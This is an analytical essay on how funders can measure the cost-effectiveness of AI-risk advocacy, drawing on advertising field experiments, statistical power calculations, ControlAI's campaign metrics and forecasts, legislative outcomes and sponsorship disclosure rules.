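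The best-known example took place in Texas in January 2006, when Governor Rick Perry's campaign let political scientists randomise its advertising. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports that the campaign spent about $2 million on the experiment's television and radio advertisements. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, the researchers randomised the launch dates in 18 of the state's 20 media markets and the weekly volume of television advertising. Pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day without mentioning the advertisements.

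Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the television advertisements ran. A week later the effect was −0.17 points. The radio advertisements had no significant effect.

J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised evaluations, bases its cost calculation on the heaviest week of television advertising, which cost about 3 million dollars. Persuading 5% of an electorate of 14 million means persuading 700,000 people, at just over 4 dollars each. But the effect lasted about a week, so holding the same gain for ten weeks would cost more than 40 dollars per person, if the advertisements kept working. An evaluator who waited three months, as the plan for the hypothetical video requires, would probably have found no effect.

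The effect may not have disappeared entirely. The estimate of −0.17 has a margin of error from about −3 to +2.6 points, so around half the original effect could have survived the week. Gerber and colleagues think the advertisements worked by priming, which means bringing a favourable thought to the front of people's minds without changing their overall judgement. This is plausible, because Perry's main advertisement consisted largely of Texan landscapes and pride in the state. An advertisement that teaches viewers an unfamiliar argument about AI might have a longer-lasting effect than Perry's did, though one that merely reminds them of a frightening film might not.

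### Paying people to watch

Researchers can test videos, films and books with an encouragement design, in which they offer randomly chosen people a reason to watch or read. The design doesn't require keeping anyone from the material, so it suits material that is already public. In one study that Aggarwal and colleagues cite, researchers paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month, and the viewers gave less conservative answers about public health and the incoming Democratic administration.

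Suppose researchers offer a random half of their participants 10 dollars to watch a long video about AI. In the group offered money, 60% watch it. In the other group, 5% find and watch it on their own. Later, 42.2% of the first group and 40% of the second hold the view that the researchers are measuring. The offer therefore raises viewing by 55 percentage points and belief by 2.2, so the estimated effect of the video on people who watched because of the offer is 2.2 ÷ 0.55, or four percentage points.

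The test is expensive because some people ignored the offer. Detecting a difference of 2.2 points takes about 8,100 people per group. If everyone with the offer watched and nobody else did, the test would need 2,450 per group. Payments would cost about $49,000, and a single survey would cost about $130,000.

Dividing by 0.55 assumes that the offer affects beliefs only through viewing. But people offered ten dollars by an organisation that is clearly worried about AI might give answers closer to its views, whether or not they watch. Paying the other half to watch a video about something else would reduce this problem. The participants still wouldn't resemble an ordinary audience, and some may play the video without watching it.

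### Natural experiments

Sometimes an accident of geography or business determines who sees a message, and researchers can treat exposure as if it were random. They need records from before and after the message appeared, and a good argument that places with and without it would otherwise have changed in the same way. Analysing existing data costs little, but campaigners can't arrange for a suitable accident to happen.

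Fox News reached the cable systems of about 20% of American towns between October 1996 and November 2000. In *The Fox News effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared changes in voting between towns that had the channel and towns that didn't. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where it was available. The result held up when DellaVigna and Kaplan compared towns within the same county or congressional district, which partly answers the objection that cable companies might have added Fox News in places that were already moving towards the Republicans. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed the approximate size of the effect with a different dataset.

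The effect on each viewer is much less certain. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on who counts as a viewer. Their 2006 working paper gave a range of 3% to 8%, with the same gain per town. A channel that moves a town's vote by half a point has persuaded 10% of its audience if 5% of the town watches, but about 3% if 15% watches. A funder can avoid this uncertainty by dividing the campaign's cost by the number of people persuaded in the whole town, which doesn't require knowing who watched.

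Television markets also cross political boundaries, so neighbouring counties can receive different advertisements. In *Political Advertising and Election Results*, Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) used these differences to study political advertising and found a meaningful effect on candidates' vote shares but none on turnout. This is one reason not to treat Acronym's turnout result as evidence that advertising never persuades.

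An evaluator might try something similar with the Future of Life Institute's North Carolina campaign. Charlotte's television stations also serve part of South Carolina, a state the campaign didn't target. If the advertisements ran on those stations, researchers could compare South Carolinians in the Charlotte market with those in other markets. But it is too late to survey these people as they were before February 2026, and existing polls probably include too few of them.

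### What 49 election experiments found

Single experiments can mislead, so *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing studies with nine new ones by the same researchers. Most of these studies tested mail, phone calls or home visits, and fewer tested television or online advertising.

| Setting | Average effect | 95% range |
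|---|---|---|
| General elections, contact in the last two months | 0.1 points | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General elections, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 points | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General elections, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 points | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Ballot measures | 3.2 points | 1.4 to 5.0 |

The first row amounts to one person persuaded in about 800, which Kalla and Broockman consider practically zero. They argue that close to a general election, voters have already heard the arguments and follow their party. Ballot measures, such as a proposed tax, carry no party label, so campaigns have more room to persuade. They draw the same conclusion about primary elections, although the range for those, −1.4 to 10.4 points, includes zero.

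Existential risk from AI has probably been more like a ballot measure than a general election, although that may change if the parties take opposing sides on it. The third row also suggests that measuring an early campaign's effect immediately can overstate its lasting effect, because the few studies that followed people up found that the early gain had faded by later surveys.

### The limit on what a test can detect

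In the worked example of a political video, Chen and colleagues assumed that one impression produces an effect of 0.05 percentage points. Detecting an effect that small would take 3.92 ÷ 0.0005², or about 16 million respondents per group. Surveying both groups at 8 dollars per person would cost about 250 million dollars. A test with 20 markets per group could not detect the effect even if everyone answered, because the remaining differences between markets would hide it. Acronym's test, with two million people, could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.34 percentage points.

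Companies that sell goods online have the same difficulty, even though they see every purchase. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 field experiments with American retailers and brokerages, in which the digital advertising cost a total of $2.8 million. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. If a campaign's measured return were 40%, an interval that wide would include both a 10% loss and a 90% gain.

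Field tests of advertising need very large samples because an advertisement costs little per person and purchases vary widely. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of a customer's spending was commonly ten times the average. Suppose the average is $7, the standard deviation is $70, and a campaign costs 10 cents per person. If half of each sale is profit, the campaign breaks even when it raises average spending by 20 cents. Reliably distinguishing that increase from no effect takes 2 × 7.84 × 70² ÷ 0.20², or about 1.9 million people per group. Lewis and Rao warn that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks of data.

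Beliefs vary less than purchases, but when impressions are cheap, the smallest effect that would justify buying them is still too small for any affordable test to distinguish from zero. If a funder will pay up to 25 dollars per additional person persuaded and an impression costs 0.9 cents, impressions are worth buying if they persuade at least 0.036% of the people who see them.

A test that detects no effect may still not tell a funder whether a campaign was worth its cost. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 election. Their sample included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They detected no effect on political knowledge, opinions of the candidates, turnout or donations. In a summary for the Cato Institute,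 the researchers say they can rule out that the advertisements raised donations by more than 2.50 dollars per person. But at 9 dollars per thousand impressions, 2.50 dollars buys about 280 impressions, so the advertisements could have raised enough in donations to cover their cost without the researchers detecting it.

### What a nonprofit can still test

Concentrating the spending on fewer people makes the effect easier to detect. At 0.9 cents per impression, showing someone 100 advertisements costs 90 cents. To meet the funder's limit of 25 dollars per person persuaded, the advertisements have to persuade 3.6% of the people who receive them, and a test can detect that with about 3,000 people per group. If the platform reaches only 60% of the people on the list, the difference between the groups shrinks to 2.2 points and the test needs 8,400 people per group. Surveying both groups would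 cost about 134,000 dollars, while the advertisements would cost less than 5,000.

This may answer a narrower question than the funder had. A hundred advertisements may bore or annoy people, so a disappointing result wouldn't prove that showing three is a poor use of money. Showing some people fewer advertisements would help only partly, because the effects of the smallest numbers would again be too small to detect.

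Measuring behaviour can require far fewer people when the behaviour is rare and someone records it. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would write to a legislator about AI anyway, and a campaign raises this to 1.5 in 1,000. This effect is also 0.05 percentage points, but detecting it takes about 78,000 people per group instead of 16 million, because outcomes vary much less when almost everyone does the same thing. The nonprofit needs a way to link letters to the two lists, including letters not sent through its own online form. It should also expect behaviour to be hard to change. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three digital field experiments in which advertisements had no detectable effect on registration.

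Organisations can also pool their tests. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) combined 819 randomised experiments by 174 public health organisations that advertised COVID-19 vaccination on Facebook and Instagram. The advertising cost about 40 million dollars, or roughly 49,000 per experiment. In the 2022 working paper, the campaigns shifted self-reported beliefs by close to 1% on average, at about 3.41 dollars per person influenced. Athey and colleagues also estimated a cost of 5.68 dollars per additional vaccination, but this figure is weaker because they used data from outside the experiments to convert beliefs into vaccinations.

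The 3.41 dollar figure comes closest to a field test of the cost formula, and it is of the same order of magnitude as the central estimate of 1.65 dollars in the AI-risk illustration. The comparison is loose because vaccination dominated the news at the time, many people were still deciding whether to get vaccinated, and the illustration counts only people who remain persuaded after three months.

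Even if AI nonprofits pooled 819 tests, each test would need about 19,000 respondents per group to detect the 0.05-point effect. The tests would also have to use the same question at the same interval after exposure, and the organisations would have to report every result. Two nonprofits could run a joint test that randomly assigns people to a film, to advertisements, to both or to neither. This would measure how much each campaign adds to the other, which the earlier example of shared credit had to assume.

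### The missing AI-risk experiment

No field experiment on AI-risk outreach seems to have been published by October 2026. The randomised tests described earlier all took place in surveys.

The makers of the chatbot that argues that AI poses an existential risk are in a good position to run a field test. AIGSI × AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone* reports that about 5% of people who see their long Reddit advertisements click on them, compared with a benchmark of 0.2% to 0.6%. Each click costs 10 to 50 cents. The makers infer from comments and users' own ratings that people are changing their minds. The click rate is impressive, but it measures curiosity, and people who already worry about AI may be the most curious.

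A first experiment could start with those clicks. The landing page would invite visitors to take a short survey and leave an email address, then randomly give half of them access to the chatbot immediately and the other half access a month later. Both groups would answer the same questions again just before the second half gets access. Comparing their answers would give an estimate of the chatbot's effect that doesn't rely on people reporting whether they changed their minds. If one visitor in ten agreed to take part and all of them answered the second survey, getting 1,570 people per group would take 31,400 clicks, which would cost $3,000 to $16,000. The result would apply to people who click on such advertisements and leave an address, and it would not measure the effect of the advertisement itself.

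### When a test is worth its cost

A test pays for itself only if it might change how someone spends money. Suppose a funder has a budget M and the test costs C. There is a probability q that the result leads to a better plan, which would increase the results per dollar by a fraction g. Ignoring any people the test itself persuades, it is worth running when

q × g > C ÷ (M − C)

With a budget of 5 million dollars, a test costing 300,000 leaves 4.7 million, so the right-hand side is about 6%. If the funder sees a one-in-five chance of finding a plan that is 50% better, the expected gain is 10% and the test is worthwhile. With a budget of 1 million, the right-hand side is 43% and the same test is not worthwhile. If several funders would act on the result, M should include all their budgets, which gives them a good reason to share the cost.

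Such improvements do happen. The canvassing group Working America ran experiments early in an election cycle to find which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. In one state, according to Kalla and Broockman, this targeting produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters from polls, past experience and intuition. Not every experiment finds such voters, so q should be well below 1.

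The funder should also calculate the smallest effect that would justify the campaign at her maximum price. If the proposed test can't reliably detect that effect, the result will probably be inconclusive whether or not the campaign works, and q is close to zero. She should then concentrate the advertising, join a larger test or spend the money on something else. For the hypothetical 10,000-dollar video, any field test large enough to be useful would cost more than the video.

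## From persuaded people to political results

A campaign can persuade people for two dollars each and still achieve nothing politically, because those people may never act on their new belief. Some funders and campaigners therefore count letters to legislators, lawmakers' signatures or new laws, and treat persuasion as a step towards these results. Counting letters doesn't require a survey, and a legislator has little reason to care whether a letter's writer changed her mind last month or ten years ago. But a letter is only an early step towards a law, and many other people and events could deserve credit for the later steps.

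ControlAI divides a distant goal into steps it can count, such as the number of lawmakers who sign a statement, and asks its staff to raise each number. In April 2026, Miotti and colleagues compared this method to a sales funnel and set out how ControlAI would use $50 million or $500 million a year to pursue an international ban on superintelligence.

### What ControlAI has counted so far

ControlAI reports all the figures in this table itself, except those in the third row, which follow from its estimate that about 2% of subscribers act on a request.

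| | By April 2026 | Forecast at 50 million dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions, paid and unpaid | About 200 million | About 2 billion paid, in the United States |
| Email subscribers or supporters | 180,000 | 2 million within a year |
| People acting on one emailed request | 3,600 | 40,000 |
| People who have written to lawmakers | 30,000 | None given |
| Messages sent to lawmakers | 200,000 | None given |
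| UK lawmakers supporting its statement | Over 110 | None given |

Dividing 200,000 messages by 30,000 people gives an average of about seven each. The cost per message is therefore about a seventh of the cost per person who writes, and an evaluator should say which one they use. A legislator's staff may well treat seven similar emails from one constituent as a single opinion.

ControlAI says that half of the lawmakers it briefed in the UK later supported its statement, which implies about 220 briefings. Adding the 89 lawmakers it briefed in Canada and 18 members of the US Congress gives about 330, which fits its claim of more than 300 meetings. Half is a high rate, but lawmakers who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more sympathetic than those who decline, and some might have signed without being briefed.

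Signing also commits lawmakers to less than ControlAI wants. The statement mentions extinction and describes superintelligence as a threat to security, but it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which the British government had already promised, rather than a ban. ControlAI has a stricter measure, the number of times a lawmaker it has briefed publicly mentions extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence. In the UK that number was 21, so at most one in ten of the lawmakers briefed had done this. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

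Miotti and colleagues think that clear numbers stop staff from fooling themselves about their progress. A commenter on the plan asked how ControlAI avoids Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people try to raise it. ControlAI answered that it had changed its goals before and was already moving beyond signatures. That is a fair answer, but a mild statement will collect more signatures than a demanding one, so the statement's wording should appear next to the count.

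### The advertising forecast

The forecast starts with 16 million dollars of advertising. At YouTube's average price of roughly 9 dollars per thousand impressions, that buys 1.8 billion impressions, which Miotti and colleagues round to 2 billion. It buys 700 million at their highest price, 23 dollars, and 5.3 billion at their lowest, 3 dollars. The arithmetic is right, but it is unclear whether the 16 million covers advertising worldwide or only in the United States. Miotti and colleagues say they assume 60% of advertising money goes to the United States, yet they need the full 16 million to reach 2 billion American impressions. If 16 million is the worldwide total, the American share buys about 1.1 billion impressions. If it is only the American share, worldwide advertising would cost nearly 27 million, more than half the budget.

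They calculate that 800 million impressions would reach every American adult three times, fewer than the seven to ten viewings they think people need to remember a message. They would therefore aim the advertisements at a tenth of adults, who would each see about 30 of them, enough to remember three or four messages.

ControlAI has gained one subscriber for every 1,100 impressions so far. Its forecast of 1.8 million new supporters from 2 billion impressions requires nearly the same rate at ten times the scale. The forecast is optimistic because the people most worried about AI have probably signed up first, and because some of the existing impressions were unpaid and came from people already interested.

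The response rate matters even more. ControlAI considers it safe to assume that the 2% rate won't fall tenfold as the list grows. If it did fall to 0.2%, a list of 2 million would produce 4,000 actions per request, hardly more than the present list does. If ControlAI spent the 16 million dollars on recruiting its new supporters and sent them one request a month for a year, each action would cost about 37 dollars at a 2% response rate and about 370 dollars at 0.2%, before staff costs. Both estimates include letters that these people would have written anyway.

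### A ten per cent chance

Miotti and colleagues estimate the chance of an international ban at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million a year. The first 10 percentage points therefore cost an average of $5 million a year each. The next 20 cost another $450 million a year, or $22.5 million each. A donor who used the first average to budget for those 20 points would underestimate their cost by a factor of more than four.

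Even the 5 million is probably too low, because the budgets are annual and ControlAI hopes to succeed "in the next few years". If it takes three years, each of the first ten percentage points costs 15 million dollars. The average also leaves out any chance of a ban without the money. If governments had a 4% chance of agreeing to a ban anyway, 50 million dollars would buy only six points, at 8.3 million each.

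The percentages themselves, as Miotti and colleagues say in a footnote, come mostly from gut feeling. They list six conditions that they considered:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
2. The cautious end of its estimates, such as impressions per dollar, holds.
3. The approach works at this scale, and donors keep paying for it.
4. The issue becomes one of the ten most important to the public in the United States and two or three other major countries.
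5. Governments understand the danger well enough not to settle for ineffective measures.
6. The major powers join the ban, or the countries that do join can deter the rest.

For there to be a 10% chance of meeting all six conditions, each needs a probability of about 68%, given that the earlier ones have been met. If each has a probability of 50%, the overall chance is 1.6%, and at 82% it is 30%. Modest disagreements about each condition therefore lead to very different estimates of the same plan's cost-effectiveness.

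Critics objected to the number soon after the plan appeared. One pointed out that the plan doesn't explain why the chance at the larger budget is 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%. Another wanted to see a record of accurate forecasts, such as earlier annual reports in which ControlAI had predicted its own costs and results. Others defended the estimate, arguing that people in this field often use rough probabilities to express confidence, and that skill at forecasting may have little to do with skill at running a nonprofit.

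ControlAI replied that two of the three authors had separately guessed similar figures. One of them had first tried to give each barrier a probability. He stopped because adding more barriers can make the product of the probabilities as low as one likes, and he used his intuitive estimate instead, which by then was somewhat lower than before. He added that any model of something as chaotic as public opinion would ultimately rest on guesses. ControlAI also changed the post's title, which had included the 10% figure.

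Agreement between two colleagues who share a strategy is weak evidence that either is right. The reply about models is better, but it is a reason to publish the guess for each barrier, so that readers can replace the guesses they doubt. Until ControlAI publishes them, a donor can treat the 10% as a sign of ControlAI's confidence but shouldn't use it to compare ControlAI with other charities.

### Whether messages change votes

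Miotti and colleagues predict that messages from constituents would get the issue "on the radar" of decision-makers, but they cite no study of whether such messages change how legislators vote. ControlAI could find out by asking its supporters to write to a randomly chosen half of a legislature and then comparing how many members of each half sponsor a bill. Even with all 435 members of the House of Representatives, the test could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 13 percentage points, or about six if no more than 5% would otherwise sponsor the bill. Ten average state legislatures have about 1,500 members between them, enough to detect a difference of about seven points even if half would have sponsored the bill anyway. Legislators talk to one another, though, so some of the effect would spread to the half that received no messages.

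Without such a test, an evaluator has to trace individual results. ControlAI's strongest example is the bill that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced in September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI wrote the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), but how much ControlAI influenced the timing is less clear, because the bill followed the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti gives much of the credit for lawmakers' alarm to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September.

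Bills from individual MPs also rarely pass, and this one was unlikely to get much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Regulation short of a ban has more momentum. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that in November a Commons committee asked for a new regulator with powers to pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment. A funder who values only a ban would count the committee's request as little progress, while one who wants general safety regulation might value it more than Sobel's bill.

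In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence in late September. Miotti says that ControlAI had shared a draft with congressional offices in both parties, but this doesn't show that ControlAI brought about the bills. Its draft would not restrict other kinds of AI development, whereas the House bill would pause the training of all systems above a certain computing threshold until a new federal department had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both bills were still in committee in November.

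### Whether support survives opposition

People give up nothing by supporting a policy in a poll, and most polls don't mention what opponents would say. In the AI Impacts survey, counterarguments reversed the average effect of arguments for AI risk. A campaign can test whether its support survives counterarguments before spending much. It could show people its message, then show a random half of them an industry advertisement that predicts lost jobs and a Chinese lead in AI, and several weeks later ask everyone whether they support a ban. The remaining supporters among those who saw the advertisement are the ones a legislator could rely on in a contested vote.

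Elections are a rougher test. In November 2026, voters in 43 cities restricted the building of data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that an exit poll found AI and data centres weighed heavily on the choice of more than half of voters. Some opposition to the industry therefore survives a real campaign. But a voter who objects to a data centre near her house may have no view on superintelligence, and the exit poll combined AI with data centres, so it is weak evidence that ControlAI's fourth condition is within reach.

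Miotti and colleagues expect little organised resistance, because almost nobody wants to die. They say a budget of 50 million dollars is at least ten times smaller than those of other major political campaigns, but argue that it could still succeed because most campaigns spend heavily on cancelling out their opponents. However, the examples they cite cost only four to eight times as much: about 400 million dollars spent on abortion, 220 million on a Californian ballot measure about gig workers and 185 million on marijuana.

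The midterm elections also showed that strict AI regulation has well-funded opponents. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation. It announced commitments of 140 million dollars and spent at least 54 million, more than ControlAI's proposed budget for a year. Its rival Public First, which Anthropic's chief executive helps to fund, says it spent over 63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules. Neither network is campaigning for a ban, and NDTV Profit describes both as promoters of AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave 116 million dollars in all, mostly to help Republicans.

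It is harder to say what this money achieved. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost his primary. The victory then hurt Leading the Future, as OpenAI's employees protested and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, which observers attributed to the industry's unpopularity.

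Public hostility can thus limit what industry money buys, as ControlAI would hope. But the industry can prevent a ban without winning the public over. Most American laws need 60 votes in the Senate, and a formal treaty needs 67, so the industry can block either by persuading a minority of senators. The claim that few interests conflict is true of preventing extinction, but not of a ban, which would cost AI companies and their investors a great deal of money whether or not the danger is real. Opponents of a ban can argue that the risk is exaggerated, and ControlAI expects them to sow doubt in this way whether or not it receives more money.

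### Harms as costs

Polarisation would hurt a treaty's chances in the Senate, where approval takes 67 of the 100 votes. November's elections left Democrats with 56 seats, so a treaty would need at least 11 Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. ControlAI expects the issue to stay nonpartisan, and Sobel's bill has supporters in several British parties. But in the United States, concern has grown mainly among liberals, and *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) suggests by its title that the ban is becoming a cause of the left. Hostility among Republicans does the most damage in states whose senators would cast the deciding votes, so an evaluator should report gains and losses by party and can give more weight to the votes the policy still needs.

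Campaigns seldom count the distress they cause. Some even treat it as a success, because they measure worry, and people who lose sleep over the risk score higher. Researchers running a randomised test could ask both groups about anxiety and sleep at little extra expense. Suppose a campaign costs 100,000 dollars, persuades 5,000 additional people and leaves 2,000 viewers sleeping badly for a month. If the funder would pay 25 dollars to prevent each such case, the harm adds 50,000 dollars, and the cost per person persuaded rises from 20 to 30 dollars. The 25 dollars is a moral judgement, but leaving distress out sets its value at zero. People who believe the risk is real may reply that some worry is appropriate. That would justify a lower figure for ordinary concern, but a lower figure would be hard to justify for insomnia that helps nobody.

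The most serious possible harm is that warnings speed up the development they are meant to prevent. One critic of ControlAI's plan pointed to Elon Musk, who worried about extinction in early emails and later helped found OpenAI. The critic argued that if people who heard the warnings responded by building the technology, politicians would seek it for military and social control. A co-author of the plan replied that OpenAI's Sam Altman was an entrepreneur and Anthropic's Dario Amodei a researcher, so each continued in his usual work. He added that democratic governments favour caution because many people share each decision. The critic answered that a politician's usual work is getting power.

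There is some historical support for the critic's view, though nobody knows whether these companies would exist without the warnings. The danger also depends on the audience. A television advertisement for the general public is unlikely to lead anyone to start an AI company, but a briefing for a defence minister might lead to a military programme. Governments have so far reacted with both caution and competition. Burnham has called for international guardrails, while Donald Trump dismisses them and has made it a priority to beat China in AI, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

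The same author argued that mass awareness is the only way he has seen proposed to achieve a ban, so there is no point in weighing its good effects against its bad ones. This argument will persuade only people who already agree that humanity can't survive without a ban. Other funders have to subtract the harm. If 50 million dollars raised the chance of a ban by ten percentage points, but also raised the chance of an arms race by four, and the arms race would do as much harm as the ban would do good, the net gain would be six points, at about 8.3 million dollars per point. If both chances rose by the same amount, there would be no net gain.

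### One legislator or thousands of voters

ControlAI's figures allow a rough comparison between briefing legislators and advertising to the public. In five months, with about one member of staff, it met 18 members of Congress. If this cost 100,000 dollars and half of those members came to support its position, as in Britain, each supporter would have cost about 11,000 dollars. That 11,000 dollars would persuade about 6,700 members of the public at the central estimate of 1.65 dollars each, but only 37 at the high-cost estimate of 300 dollars. At the high-cost estimate, briefings are more cost-effective if one member of Congress matters more than 37 voters, which is hard to dispute. At the central estimate, a member would have to matter more than 6,700 voters, or about 1% of the adults in a House district, which is less clear.

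Some members matter far more than others. Casar, who came to take extinction risk seriously through Yudkowsky and Soares's book, chairs the progressive caucus in the House and introduced the ban bill there. If he did so because of the book, he may have done more for a ban than several million viewers of an advertisement. But Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't have known in advance which reader would do this. The average value of a reader includes both Casar and everyone who stopped after ten pages, and another book may not reach anyone like him.

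Burnham's case shows that a well-placed listener may rely on sources a campaign doesn't control. At the end of November he announced a cabinet committee on AI and put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* traces his concern to conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. It doesn't mention the 70 lawmakers who had written to him in September, though their letter may have made him more inclined to ask. His proposals require human control of AI and independent checks on developers, but not a ban.

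Officeholders also leave. The previous Labour government promised AI legislation and never introduced it, and anyone who had spent years persuading its ministers had to start again when Burnham took over. Voters stay on the electoral roll, although they need reminders because their new beliefs fade. The two approaches may also depend on each other, because a legislator convinced by a briefing still has to believe that voters will support her. To measure this, ControlAI could brief a random half of the legislators in several states, then ask supporters to write to a random half of the briefed legislators and a random half of the others. If briefings worked much better where constituents had also written, the figure of 11,000 dollars per legislator would be too low, because it leaves out the cost of finding people to write.

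## What funders and campaigns disclose, and what they could

Other funders need to know what a campaign cost and achieved so that they can repeat what worked, and viewers need to know who paid for a message so that they can decide how far to trust it. A nonprofit can meet one need and neglect the other. It might publish detailed spending on a forum that only donors read but leave the sponsor's name off its videos, or it might name the sponsor on every video but not report which campaigns failed.

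### What other funders can find out

People who want more openness about AI safety grants often cite GiveWell, which was the model for Abramovitch's YouTube ranking. GiveWell publishes editable spreadsheets, has explained its thinking on a blog since it started, and keeps a public list of its mistakes. Abramovitch acknowledges that AI safety funders may do similar calculations in private. If so, other donors can't use those calculations, and nobody outside can correct them.

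The budget of Rational Animations shows how far off an estimate based on public records can be. Abramovitch found 2.785 million dollars in grants from Open Philanthropy and 400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy that collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He added about 10% for funding missing from the records, which brought his estimate to about 3.5 million. The channel then told him that its grants came to 4,395,132 dollars. A cost-effectiveness score based on his estimate would have been 25% too high. If the records for the two large funders were complete, other sources gave 1.2 million dollars, nearly four times what Abramovitch had allowed for them. A channel funded entirely by private donations would be even harder to assess.

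Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, lists its grants with amounts and a short description of each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, publishes a similar list. The Long-Term Future Fund does too, and has sometimes explained some of its grants at greater length. These lists show donors that a channel received money, but seldom what the funder expected in return or whether it got it. When The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on the push to recruit creators, Coefficient Giving declined to comment and Tallinn didn't respond.

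Manifund makes much more public, because applicants post their proposals on its website. In one proposal, a team led by Akshyae Singh of the Frame Fellowship asked for up to 55,000 dollars to pay 100 creators for about 275 videos. The team forecast 11 to 14 million views at 3.90 to 5 dollars per thousand, and compared this cost with 10 to 30 dollars for traditional advertising. The comparison favors the proposal, since ControlAI uses an average of 9 dollars for YouTube, and a view of a short clip may hold someone's attention for only a few seconds. But the forecast is specific enough for a funder to check later if someone publishes the actual spending and views.

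Some donors on Manifund also explain their decisions. One who gave 10,000 dollars to a blogging fellowship wrote that producing writers seemed at least as important as producing writing, and that Manifund itself had struggled to find good writers. This explanation lets other donors disagree with the reasoning or notice that Manifund might benefit from the fellowship, which they couldn't do from a list of amounts alone.

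The Future of Life Institute discloses less about its programme for creators. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the institute had funded 30 projects by April 2026, and its application form gave a planned budget of $100,000 a month. If it spent that much for a year, the projects received an average of $40,000 each. The institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* page doesn't list recipients, amounts or results, so readers can't check this guess or find out which projects failed.

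Failures are the hardest results to find. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the Frame Fellowship's organisers call their first cohort a success and write that many fellows' audiences grew between twofold and twelvefold, which leaves out the other fellows. A table of every fellow's audience before and after the programme would show how the typical fellow did. The same figures for applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a rough idea of how much the fellowship contributed to that growth.

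### When a campaign has to name its sponsor

The US Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive advertising. Under its guides, someone who recommends a product should disclose a connection with the seller if a significant minority of the audience wouldn't expect it and would judge the recommendation differently if they knew about it. Payment usually meets that test. Each new post needs its own disclosure, because viewers may have missed the earlier ones. A paid review needs one even if it includes criticism. The guides aren't law, but the agency can use the general ban on deceptive advertising to act against people who ignore them.

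These rules are a poor fit for outreach about extinction risk. A creator paid by a publisher to recommend *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is promoting a product, but one paid by a nonprofit to explain the dangers of superintelligence isn't obviously selling anything. The FTC also has no jurisdiction over political advertisements, and a video that urges viewers to demand a ban from Congress may well count as one.

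Sponsors that don't sell the product themselves can still fall under disclosure rules. Ward and Smith's *The #AD Vantage Point*, a law firm's commentary, describes warning letters that the Federal Trade Commission sent to two trade associations and 12 health influencers over posts about the safety of the sweetener aspartame. Some of the influencers had used Instagram's "Paid partnership" label, but the agency considered that label and the tags #ad and #sponsored inadequate. According to Finnegan, another law firm, a post that makes an endorsement in both text and video needs a disclosure in both, because people often watch without reading the caption. A charity that warns about superintelligence is in a different position, because the letters concerned a product and trade associations serve businesses.

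The Federal Election Commission (FEC) regulates election messages. According to Mondaq's *FEC Disclaimer Update*, a paid online message needs a disclaimer if a federal political committee sponsors it, if it urges people to elect or defeat a named federal candidate, or if it asks for money to influence federal elections. Certain other advertisements related to federal elections also need one. A nonprofit's video about extinction that mentions no candidate or election would normally not need a disclaimer.

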